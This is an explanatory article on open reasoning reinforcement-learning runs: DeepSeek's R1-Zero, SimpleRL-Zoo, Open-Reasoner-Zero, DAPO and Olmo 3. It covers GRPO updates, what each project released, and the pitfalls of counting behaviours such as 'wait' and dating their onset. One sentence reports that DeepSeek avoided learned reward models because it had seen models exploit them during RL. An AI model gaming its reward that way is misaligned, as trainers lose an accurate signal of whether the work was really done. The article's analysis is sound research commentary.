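# How behaviors emerge in open reasoning-RL runs: evidence from training logs and checkpoints

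## What is a reasoning-RL run, and what did DeepSeek report from its own?

Reasoning reinforcement learning (reasoning RL) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write the high-scoring ones. The training provides no worked solutions. Over thousands of these adjustments, the responses tend to change in ways that the reward does not directly target. They often grow longer, may come to include passages that re-check earlier steps, and sometimes drift between languages. The Chinese company DeepSeek brought the method to wide attention in January 2025 with a model called R1-Zero. Since then, several groups have done similar training in public and released the records, so other researchers can look for when a behavior appeared and what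 else was changing at the time.

Such a run starts from a base model, a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text but not yet trained to follow instructions. Given a math question, it may answer or ramble on without stopping. R1-Zero's base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. In the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues explain that they skipped SFT because they expected human-written reasoning to limit what the model would explore. Applying RL with checkable rewards straight to a base model is now called zero RL, or R1-Zero-style training.

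### One training step

Take a single problem. The current model samples a group of responses to it, called rollouts, with some randomness in the choice of each token so that the responses differ. A rule then scores every rollout. For a math problem the rule compares the final answer with a stored one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. What the algorithm needs next is a sense of whether a given score is good for this problem, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used, gets it from the group itself. It computes an advantage for each rollout:

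$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, while $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards across all $G$ rollouts in the group. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a group size of 8 for zero RL on ten open base models. If 2 of the 8 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. (Software that computes the sample standard deviation, dividing by 7 instead of 8, gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The update then makes the two correct responses more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

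A correct rollout counts for more when few others in its group are correct. Its advantage is about +2.65 if it is the only correct one of 8, but only +0.38 if 7 are correct. If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who peer-reviewed DeepSeek's work, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* that there is no learning signal when no guess in the group is correct. So the method needs a base model that already solves some of the problems some of the time.

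The advantage is one number for a whole response, which may run to thousands of tokens. A rollout that wanders into a dead end and then reaches the right answer gets credit for the dead end too. Kambhampati objects on this ground to the idea that a model trained only on outcomes has learned something about process. I.e., a phrase may spread through the rollouts because it helps, or because it happened to sit in responses that won for other reasons, and the reward doesn't separate the two cases. (Length has a further complication, since some versions of the GRPO loss carry a length bias of their own.)

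The full objective adds two brakes. For each rollout $o_i$ to a question $q$, GRPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i \mid q)}$$

averaged over the group. The ratio $\rho_i$ measures how much more likely the rollout is under the model being updated, $\pi_\theta$, than under the slightly older model that wrote it, $\pi_{old}$. The two differ because sampling is slow and trainers do it in bulk: DeepSeek had R1-Zero write 8,192 responses at a time and then spent them on 16 successive updates of 512 each. Clipping removes the incentive to push a good rollout's probability beyond $1+\varepsilon$ times its old value on the strength of one batch. The second term charges the model for drifting away from a reference copy $\pi_{ref}$.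 DeepSeek set its weight $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so this brake slowed the drift without tying the model to its starting point.

GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO gets its baseline from a second neural network, called a value model, which learns to predict the eventual reward from a partly written response. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. GRPO drops it and uses the group's average reward as the baseline instead.

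### What a run leaves behind

Training software typically logs averages at each step, such as average reward and average response length. These averages take little storage and cover the whole run, so they are useful for finding when something changed, but they give little information about what changed. If the average length doubles, every response may have doubled in length, or a minority may now repeat the same text until they reach the length limit.

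A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at a given step. Anyone with the hardware can load it and test it as many times as they like, on problems the trainers never considered. Checkpoints give less precise dates for when a behavior began, because a behavior that appears in one checkpoint but not the previous one could have started at any step in between. The tester's prompts and sampling settings may also differ from those used in training.

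Stored rollouts are the texts that the reward scored. With them, someone who doubts a word count can recount with a different word list, or read the responses from before and after a spike. They also take up the most storage relative to how much of them anyone will read. R1-Zero's run produced about 5.3 million rollouts (10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each).

### DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero

Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy score and a format score. For accuracy, math answers had to match the reference and code had to pass test cases. The format score checked whether the model had put its reasoning between designated tags. The prompt instructed the model to reason before answering but gave no advice on how to reason. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale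 RL. Training took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives the cost as $202,000 at rental prices.

On AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several samples raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, a benchmark whose problems are sorted by difficulty, accuracy on the three easier levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

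Average response length on the training problems rose along with accuracy, which DeepSeek attributes to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That explanation is hard to reconcile with the change at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. DeepSeek reports that both length and accuracy jumped as a result. The explanation fits the earlier increase better, because the maximum was fixed until then.

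To track reflection, DeepSeek had three people propose words that signal it and merged their lists into ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose 5- to 7-fold over the run. DeepSeek doesn't specify whether it counted per response or per thousand tokens, and this matters quite a lot, since responses were getting much longer over the same steps. A longer response will contain more instances of "but" whether or not it contains any more checking. (DeepSeek-V3-Base could also produce reflective text before any RL, so the starting level wasn't zero.)

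The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages. That may be right, but the spikes come at roughly the point where the team doubled the length cap, and the analysis of "wait" doesn't mention the cap. The old cap may have cut off responses that kept re-checking, so that they scored zero for lack of a final answer, and the new cap may have let them finish and earn reward. The timing could also be a coincidence. A checkpoint from just before step 8,200 and a few hundred rollouts from either side of that step would help a lot in determining which explanation is right.

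DeepSeek uses the phrase "aha moment" both for this sudden rise in "wait" and for one excerpt from an intermediate version of the model. In the excerpt, the model tries to solve $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$ by squaring both sides. It reaches a quartic equation, then breaks off with a string of "wait"s and writes "That's an aha moment I can flag here." It returns to the original equation and squares both sides again, just as it did the first time. The printed text stops there, so a reader can't tell whether the first attempt contained an error or whether the second did any better. The excerpt is also a single rollout that the trainers picked, so it illustrates the style vividly but doesn't show how common such passages were at that step.

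DeepSeek reports even less about language mixing. R1-Zero occasionally combined English and Chinese in one response, and DeepSeek suggests this happened because the base model's training data were mostly in those two languages. It doesn't report how often R1-Zero did this or when it began. The only language-consistency curve in *DeepSeek-R1* is for a different, much smaller model with 7 billion parameters, which had already been through SFT.

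R1-Zero is a different model from DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built afterwards for users. R1's training began with thousands of example responses in a conversational, first-person style. Human annotators created some by rewriting R1-Zero's reasoning, and another language model produced more in the same style. DeepSeek cautions that the vivid reasoning patterns users see in R1 "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". A transcript in which R1 second-guesses itself is therefore weak evidence about what RL does to a base model.

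### What DeepSeek released and what it withheld

DeepSeek published the weights of R1-Zero, R1 and six smaller models trained to imitate R1's outputs, along with code for running them. It also put the work through peer review at Nature, which is unusual for an AI company. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team responded to reviewers' comments by reducing anthropomorphic descriptions and clarifying what kinds of data it had used.

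DeepSeek's technical report announces a public release of its SFT and RL data, but has "xxx" in place of the link, with a note that reviewers received the data as an attachment. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the Nature article by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), promises "data samples". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an outside review of the model by Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), describes R1-Zero's training data as coming "from unknown sources". The number of questions is also unclear. DeepSeek equates a run of 10,400 steps at 32 questions each to 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 questions, but its table of RL data lists about 80,000 reasoning prompts.

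Marjanović and colleagues also say DeepSeek released its code, but the only code on DeepSeek's own list is for running a finished model. The list includes no training code, intermediate checkpoints of R1-Zero or archive of rollouts. Outsiders therefore have the logged averages as figures in a paper, the weights from one point in training, and an excerpt from one rollout. They can compare R1-Zero with its base model, but they can't examine it at step 4,000 or step 8,100, or change one setting and rerun training to see whether the use of "wait" still spikes.

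Other researchers needed runs of their own, but each one would take roughly 100,000 GPU hours at R1-Zero's scale. Smaller models were the obvious substitute, though DeepSeek's results with them were mixed. Its early attempts with a 7-billion- and a 16-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the responses became repetitive as they lengthened. In the same report, however, Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates of zero RL, compared with 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version. Zeng and colleagues say they undertook their project partly because nobody knew whether what DeepSeek saw in a 671-billion-parameter model would also appear in smaller and weaker base models. They trained each of their models on roughly 8,000 problems, rewarded only correctness, and tested the models every five steps.

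## Which open runs published their records, and what did each release?

Four projects have published detailed accounts of reasoning RL on open models: SimpleRL-Zoo, Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and Olmo 3. All four offer training curves, training code and the problems used for training. Only the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which built Olmo 3, also announced training logs and intermediate checkpoints. For the other three projects, outsiders can see how the averages changed but can't load the model from the middle of training. None of the four lists an archive of rollouts among its releases.

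### Models and training problems

SimpleRL-Zoo covers the widest range of base models: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, two Mistral models (7B and 24B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B and five general Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B parameters. Zeng and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for all ten but varied the prompts and training problems. From the training data of GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH, they built three sets of roughly 8,000 problems each. The easy set combines GSM8K with MATH's lowest difficulty level, the medium set uses MATH levels 1–4, and the hard set uses levels 3–5. They chose a set to suit each model, because training failed when the problems were too hard for it, and they gave simpler prompts to Llama, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen models. Differences between models may therefore reflect the prompt or the problem set as well as the base model.

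*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 32B on about 129,000 math and reasoning problems. The 32B model trained for 1,100 steps on the full set, then for 100 more, with a falling learning rate, on about 13,000 problems that it had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts. A shift in the averages over those last 100 steps could come from the harder problems rather than from any new behavior.

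*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, began with an attempt to replicate DeepSeek's zero-RL result of 47% on AIME 2024 with a 32B Qwen model. Plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B reached only 30%, and *DAPO* suggests that DeepSeek's report may have left out important details. Several changes to the algorithm raised the score to 50%. The dataset has 17,000 competition problems. A language model rewrote many of them so that every answer is an integer, which makes errors in checking answers less likely.

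*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of reasoning run. The RL-Zero runs apply RL directly to the 7B base model, with separate runs for math, code, instruction following and general chat, and one on a mixture of all four. "Zero" means that the model skips fine-tuning before RL, though it has already seen reasoning traces, which were deliberately included in its mid-training. The Think runs, at 7B and 32B, start from models that have already gone through SFT on long reasoning traces and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one given response over another. The preferred responses came from a 32B Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6B Qwen3 model. The Think records therefore show what RL adds to a model that already reasons at length.

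The math run of RL-Zero used 13,314 problems, many of them from the DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero datasets. Ettinger and colleagues removed problems that overlapped with their pretraining or test data and those that the base model solved in all 8 attempts. Reusing other projects' problems is a benefit of open data, but it also means that any agreement between these projects doesn't come from independent sets of problems.

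Two other projects from 2025 allow narrower comparisons. Xiaomi trained MiMo-7B with RL on about 130,000 math and code problems. It released the weights of its base model, its SFT model and two RL models, one trained directly from the base and one trained after SFT, so testers can compare the two routes from the same base model. Tina, from the University of Southern California, applies RL to a 1.5B model that had already learned to imitate R1's outputs, so it isn't zero RL. The training is inexpensive and updates only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA). The team announced the release of its code, logs, weights and checkpoints.

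### Rewards and update rules

SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero both give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no separate format reward. Open-Reasoner-Zero still teaches a format indirectly, because its checker looks for the answer between designated tags.

DAPO rewards a correct response with +1 and an incorrect one with −1, then adds a penalty for length. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, falls linearly to −1 at 20,480, and stays there. A correct response of 18,432 tokens, halfway between those limits, thus earns $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The penalty matters when interpreting DAPO's length curve because it discouraged longer responses near the upper limit.

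The Olmo 3 math runs also use rewards of 1 and 0. Code has to pass test cases, and instruction-following responses have to meet every constraint in the prompt. General chat has no such rule, so a language model (Qwen3 32B) scores each response between 0 and 1. The Think runs mix all four domains, so their overall reward depends partly on Qwen3 32B's scores. Ettinger and colleagues also plot the rewards separately by verifier, and these curves are easier to interpret.

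The update rules differ too. Open-Reasoner-Zero uses PPO. Hu and colleagues set its two discounting parameters to 1, and the advantage at token $t$ then reduces to

$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction of it just before that token. Tokens in the same response can receive different credit, whereas GRPO gives all of them the same. If the value model already expects success, the remaining tokens of a correct response get little.

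DAPO keeps GRPO's group baseline but changes the clipping, which it applies to each token. With the usual limit of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability from 0.01 once it reaches 0.012 on one batch of rollouts. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 to give rare tokens more room to increase. This plausibly matters for any behavior the base model seldom shows, since the words that begin it will be rare at first. DAPO also discards problems that the model always or never solves and samples replacements, and it weights every token equally in the loss, so tokens in long responses no longer count for less.

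Olmo 3's algorithm, OlmoRL, adopts most of these changes and also drops GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +0.75 and each incorrect one gets −0.25. If only 1 of 8 is correct, it gets +0.875, about 1.2 times as much as each correct rollout in the first case. Under standard GRPO, that ratio would be about 1.5. Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and OlmoRL all omit the KL penalty, which discourages drifting from a reference model, so nothing in their objectives pulls the model back toward its starting point.

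### Steps are not a common unit

Hu and colleagues report that Open-Reasoner-Zero beat DeepSeek's 32B Qwen run with a tenth of the training steps. But each Open-Reasoner-Zero step samples 64 responses to each of 128 problems, 8,192 in all, and makes a single update to the model, while a step in R1-Zero's run used only 512 responses. Over 1,200 steps, Open-Reasoner-Zero used about 9.8 million responses. If DeepSeek's Qwen run had R1-Zero's step size, it used only about 6.1 million responses over ten times as many steps.

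DAPO claims to have needed half as many steps as DeepSeek, counting each gradient update on 512 responses as a step, so the comparison is probably fairer. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero math run trained on 256 responses per step, or 512,000 over 2,000 steps. The same step number can therefore mark very different points in training in different projects' curves.

### What each project released

In the table, "not listed" means the project's release announcement doesn't list the item. This is weaker evidence of a missing item than a search that found nothing, since projects sometimes add files later.

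| | SimpleRL-Zoo | Open-Reasoner-Zero | DAPO | Olmo 3 RL-Zero (math) | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10 base models, 0.5B–32B | Qwen2.5 base, 0.5B–32B | Qwen2.5-32B base | Olmo 3 Base 7B | Olmo 3 7B and 32B after SFT and DPO |
| Algorithm | GRPO | PPO, no KL penalty | Modified GRPO, no KL penalty | OlmoRL (modified GRPO), no KL penalty | OlmoRL, no KL penalty |
| Reward | Correctness, 1 or 0 | Correctness, 1 or 0 | Correctness, +1 or −1, with length penalty | Correctness, 1 or 0 | Rule checks and LLM judge |
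| Training problems | About 8,000 per difficulty level | About 129,000 | 17,000 | 13,314 | 104,869 |
| Steps | At least 100 (Mistral-24B) | 1,100 + 100 (32B) | Half of DeepSeek's Qwen-32B run | 2,000 | 1,400 (7B), 750 (32B) |
| Curves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raw logs | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed; values available from a rerun | Linked in the technical report | Linked in the technical report |
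| Intermediate checkpoints | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, per the technical report | Yes, per the technical report |
| Rollouts | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Many developers use "checkpoint" for any set of weights, including a finished model, so a release of "checkpoints" may not include intermediate weights. The SimpleRL team's project page, *simpleRL reason* (2025), announces "checkpoints" for February 2025, but the matching collection, hkust-nlp's *SimpleRL* (2025), holds two finished models. The project page dates the release of the code and all ten SimpleRL-Zoo models to 24 March 2025. Zeng and colleagues tested their models every five steps, so they must have had intermediate weights during training, but the announcement covers only one model per base model.

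The same ambiguity affects Olmo 3. One of its developers wrote in a release post, Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, that the RL-Zero release includes a "series of checkpoints", which could mean one final model for each domain. Ettinger and colleagues state more clearly that their release covers training data, code and intermediate checkpoints "for all stages of development", which include RL.

Ai2's statements about logs conflict. According to the release post, they were available from the first day. The model card for an updated math run, Ai2's *Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math*, still lists them as "coming soon", but the technical report's front page links to training logs for the 7B RL-Zero runs and for Think at both sizes. The card seems outdated, since it also has "TBD" in place of the paper and names the code dataset as the training data for a math model. Logs for the original RL-Zero runs therefore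 seem to have been released. It is less clear whether they include the 3.1 reruns, because the front page labels the logs "Olmo-3" and gives the 3.1 versions separate names elsewhere.

General inventories of openness don't help much with this question. The European Open Source AI Index's *Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero Code* (2026) confirms that the model's weights, data and training code are public, but the index has no category for logs or intermediate checkpoints.

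Storage seems a weak reason for leaving out rollouts. The 7B Think run trained on about 717,000 responses. At an average of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens each and about 4 bytes per token, their text would take up roughly 30 to 40 gigabytes, about as much as two or three checkpoints of a 7B model at 16-bit precision (about 14 gigabytes each).

### What outsiders can do with each kind of record

A published curve shows only what the trainers chose to plot. Zeng and colleagues plot the share of responses cut off at the length limit beside the average length of those that ended normally, so readers can spot growth in length that consists of endless repetition. Raw logs are better because they give exact values and often include quantities that were never plotted. To compare their run with DAPO, Ettinger and colleagues took exact scores and GPU hours from a rerun of DAPO in verl, an open training framework.

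Checkpoints let researchers test a model at successive points in training, for example to see whether it switches languages on chemistry problems. Comparing only the base and final weights would miss a behavior that rose and then disappeared. Ai2 also released the post-SFT and post-DPO models for Olmo 3 Think, so researchers can check whether a behavior was present before RL began.

Checkpoints and training problems can partly make up for missing rollouts, since anyone can sample new responses to the same problems, but these won't be the responses that the reward scored. New samples are an even less exact substitute for Olmo 3 RL-Zero's rollouts. Its sampling software may lag the latest weights by up to 8 steps and can load new weights halfway through a response, so one rollout may contain text from several versions of the model.

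Code and data let other researchers repeat a run with one change, which is the most direct way to test what caused a behavior, but repeating a run can take a lot of compute. The original 7B Think run took about 15 days on 72 GPUs, or about 26,000 GPU hours. Ettinger and colleagues later repeated it in 6 days with faster software and got similar performance, so at least the final result was reproducible.

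Outsiders have already trained new models from the Olmo 3 release. *OlmoLogic 7B Think* started from Ai2's DPO model and added logic problems to the RL data. A second outside model, *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* (not an Ai2 release, despite the name), continued training the finished Think model on the original data for about 1,850 more steps, to match OlmoLogic's total of 3,350. It is a useful control because the original Think model had less than half that much RL. The extra training lowered its open-ended chat score by 10.5 points, so a similar loss in OlmoLogic wouldn't be good evidence that the logic problems caused it. The control is imperfect because OlmoLogic also raised the maximum prompt length from 2,048 to 5,000 tokens.

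Ai2's own update of RL-Zero, from version 3.0 to 3.1, is harder to interpret because it changed several things at once. Ai2 raised the response limit from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, began training on cut-off responses that it had previously ignored, and fixed some details of the loss calculation. The new math run improved more slowly at first but ended higher. Ettinger and colleagues credit mainly the first two changes, but comparing the two curves can't separate the changes' effects. That would take further runs that make one change at a time, which the public code and data are enough to support.

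## How is a behavior counted, and how is its onset dated?

A claim that self-checking became twice as common during a run depends on a rule for what counts as self-checking. Researchers have mostly used keyword searches, labels from another language model (an LLM judge) or labels from human readers. These methods can give different sizes for the same change, and in at least one case they gave opposite directions.

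### Keyword counts

Hu and colleagues searched Open-Reasoner-Zero's responses for five patterns: "wait,", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively," and "however,". A response with any of them counts as a "reflection response". The search costs almost nothing and anyone with the text can repeat it exactly, but the result depends on length. Suppose these words turn up at random, 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens on average. Among responses that are $L$ thousand tokens long, the share with at least one match is

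$$1 - e^{-0.5L}$$

The share is 39% for responses of 1,000 tokens and 86% for responses of 4,000, so it could more than double if responses got longer, without any of the words becoming more frequent.

In the project, correct reflection responses were longer than the average response throughout training. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses more "thinking time" when it reflects, but the keyword search could also contribute to the difference. Longer responses have more chances to contain "however,", so a search for almost any fairly common word would tend to select them.

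*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applied two older word lists to the same Olmo 3 RL-Zero checkpoints. Between the base model and the final checkpoint, the count for DeepSeek's ten words rose 1.9-fold, from 13.7 to 25.8 per 1,000 tokens, and the count for SimpleRL-Zoo's seven rose 5.6-fold, from 15.1 to 84.0. Kou and colleagues report both counts per 1,000 tokens, but the second is probably per response. The lists share "wait", "however" and "retry", which can account for at most 25.8 of the 84.0. SimpleRL-Zoo's other four entries ("recheck", "rethink", "try again" and "alternatively") would therefore have to occur at least 58 times per 1,000 tokens, which is very unlikely. If the count is per response, the 5.6-fold increase reflects longer responses as well as more frequent use of the words. The same may be true of DeepSeek's own counts for R1-Zero, which Kou and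 colleagues describe as unnormalized.

Counting only one exact form of a word can hide a change in how often a model uses it. Over the Olmo 3 run, "wait" in any form rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens, but the share written as "Wait," (with the comma) fell from 88.9% to 37.5% because the model increasingly wrote things like "Wait no". A search for "Wait," alone would have found almost no change, from about 4.4 to 4.7 per 1,000 tokens (the overall rate multiplied by the share).

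Open-Reasoner-Zero's pattern for "wait" includes the comma too, though this probably mattered little. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems from MATH, Kou and colleagues found the word in any spelling only 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens from the final 32B model. Its rate in the final 7B model rounds to zero. The responses counted as reflection late in training must therefore have matched mostly other patterns, and "however," seems the most likely. In Kou and colleagues' own zero-RL runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "however" made up at least 99.6% of the sentence openings that matched their list of reflective expressions. A solution can easily use "however" to introduce a contrast without re-checking anything.

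### Labels from a language model

Zeng and colleagues argue that keywords are only weakly related to behaviors such as verification, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the responses instead. It looked for four behaviors:

- backtracking: finding an error and explicitly changing the approach
- verification: systematically checking intermediate results
- subgoal setting: breaking a problem into smaller steps
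- enumeration: working through multiple cases

Zeng and colleagues take their scheme from earlier work by Gandhi and colleagues, but they replace backward chaining, which they considered irrelevant to their task, with enumeration. They report the share of responses that contain each behavior, so response length can affect this measure too.

On DeepSeek-Math-7B, the keyword measure stayed low and nearly flat during training, while the behaviors GPT-4o identified rose markedly. Zeng and colleagues then read through behaviors that GPT-4o had recorded and concluded that many involve none of the keywords.

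The printed examples support this less well than Zeng and colleagues suggest. In one, the model calculates the dot product and the magnitudes only once each, as ordinary steps in finding the angle between two lines, but they describe the response as verifying implicitly by recalculating them. In another, which they present as backtracking without keywords, the response contains "Let's try again", and "try again" is on their keyword list. The model does detect that its numbers average 23 instead of the required 42. It then tries a different pair, gets 27 and submits that, which happens to be correct, but it never fixes the arithmetic slip that caused the mismatch.

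The judge's instructions may also have inflated the counts. GPT-4o was told to "actively identify and emphasize" beneficial behaviors and encouraged to report others that weren't on the list. It would plausibly find more to report in a complete solution than in a base model's rambling. Before training, DeepSeek-Math-7B's response to the angle problem contained a question about what the problem meant, but no solution. Some of the rise in judged verification may therefore come from responses starting to contain solutions.

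The keywords still clearly miss checks phrased in other ways. Reading only the behaviors that GPT-4o recorded can reveal false alarms, but not how many behaviors GPT-4o missed or whether it missed more of them early in training than late.

### A blind audit of two judges

Human readers can settle such disagreements, but reading is slow and the samples tend to be small. Kou and colleagues asked ten annotators with PhD-level training to label 60 sentences, some from the Olmo 3 base model and some from late in the RL-Zero math run. (The main text identifies the later source as the last checkpoint, but the appendix lists step 1900, slightly earlier.) The annotators decided whether each sentence revised earlier reasoning, for example by changing a value or restarting a derivation. They agreed on labels through discussion, without seeing suggested answers. Two language models labeled the same sentences.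 Kou and colleagues then weighted the results to estimate the share of all sentences that are revisions.

| Labels from | Base model | Late in RL-Zero | Agreement with humans (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% | 0.64 |

The last column measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Qwen2.5-7B scores only slightly below gpt-oss-20b, but revisions became half as common by Qwen2.5-7B's labels and about twelve times as common by the human labels.

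This can happen because a trend depends on where the errors fall as well as how many there are. Let $p$ be the true share of revisions, $s$ the share of true revisions that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of other sentences that it flags by mistake. The judge then reports

$$q = f + (s - f)\,p$$

If $s$ and $f$ stay constant and $s$ is larger than $f$, $q$ always moves in the same direction as $p$, so the bias can distort the size of a trend but not reverse it. If the human labels are correct, Qwen2.5-7B must have wrongly flagged at least 25% of the base model's non-revisions, but at most about 15% of those from the later checkpoint. Its error rate changed with the text it judged, and checking it only on the finished model would have missed this.

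The human figures are rough too. The 95% confidence interval for the later checkpoint runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. It is wide partly because the audit deliberately included many sentences with reflection markers, which left fewer to represent the rest of the text. If 10 of the sampled sentences represent 80% of a checkpoint's text, changing one label moves the estimate by 8 percentage points. There was also no independent second set of human labels, so nobody knows how often another panel would have disagreed. The audit is therefore good evidence that one judge over-counted revisions in the base model, but much weaker evidence about how much revisions rose.

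The audit still changed what Kou and colleagues reported. Qwen2.5-7B's labels for their full sample had shown revisions falling from 18.0 to 13.8 per 100 sentences over the run. They moved this result out of their main text, following a rule they had set before the audit. The audit doesn't directly discredit SimpleRL-Zoo's labels, which came from GPT-4o, a different and much larger model that labeled whole responses. But SimpleRL-Zoo's trends would be much more convincing with human labels from both ends of a run.

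### Sampling settings

Anyone who counts behaviors in checkpoints also has to choose how to sample from them, including the temperature $T$, which controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens. The model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, and sampling uses probabilities proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. A token that is twice as likely as another at temperature 1.0 is about 3.2 times as likely at 0.6.

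Sampling temperature can greatly affect a word count. Olmo 3 RL-Zero's final checkpoint wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at temperature 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6, while the base model wrote it about 5 times at either setting. The increase over training was therefore about 2.5-fold at temperature 1.0 and 15-fold at 0.6.

Repetition probably explains part of the gap. At temperature 0.6, 29.1% of the final checkpoint's responses reached the length limit, compared with 17.8% for the base model. A response that repeated "Wait," up to an 8,192-token limit could contain about 4,000 instances, as many as appear in roughly 330,000 tokens of the checkpoint's ordinary output at temperature 1.0. Counting only finished responses reduces this effect, but it also discards long responses that were still making progress.

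No fixed correction converts counts from one temperature to another. At step 400, always choosing the most likely token gave a 1.55-fold increase over the base model, almost the same as the 1.58-fold increase at temperature 1.0. The sensitivity to temperature seems to have developed later in the run. Sampling at the training temperature makes sense for learning what the reward acted on during training. SimpleRL-Zoo's experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B support this choice, since models trained at higher temperatures often became repetitive when tested without random sampling.

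The count also depends on the choice of problems. Among finished responses, Kou and colleagues measured a 1.5-fold increase in "wait" on AIME 2024 and a 3.7-fold increase on GSM8K. On MMLU-Pro science and engineering questions, using a standard prompt with five worked examples, even the final checkpoint produced the word only 0.22 times per 1,000 tokens.

### The jump near step 680

Problems in counting a behavior also affect how its onset is dated. Around step 680 of an Open-Reasoner-Zero run, reward, average response length and the average length of correct reflection responses all began rising faster. Hu and colleagues read outputs from before and after this point and found more pronounced reflection in the later ones. They call the behavior emergent and do not identify its cause.

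The three curves provide less confirmation than three independent measurements would. They would tend to move together whatever the cause, because correct reflection responses count toward the average response length and correct answers determine the reward. None of the curves measures how often the model reflected. The evidence for a change in reflection itself comes from the manual reading, but the paper doesn't say how many outputs were read or whether the readers knew if each came from before or after step 680. If they knew, they may well have found more reflection after the jump because they expected to.

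Random variation between steps is easier to rule out. Each step's averages covered 128 problems, and much of the variation comes from which problems are drawn. If the share of correct responses varies across problems with a standard deviation of 0.35 (an illustrative figure), the average reward at one step has a standard error of $0.35/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.03$. The draw of problems could therefore easily produce a jump of 3 percentage points at a single step, but it is very unlikely to produce a shift that lasts for dozens of steps. So the curve probably did bend in this run.

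It is harder to tell whether the bend marks anything special, because Hu and colleagues picked out step 680 after seeing the curves, and every uneven curve has a steepest part. Suppose someone divides a 1,000-step run into 20 stretches and tests each for an unusual rise, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test. If the tests are independent and nothing unusual happened, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A fair test would set the measure and the size of the jump in advance, or compare the largest jump in the run with the largest jumps in simulated runs that improve smoothly.

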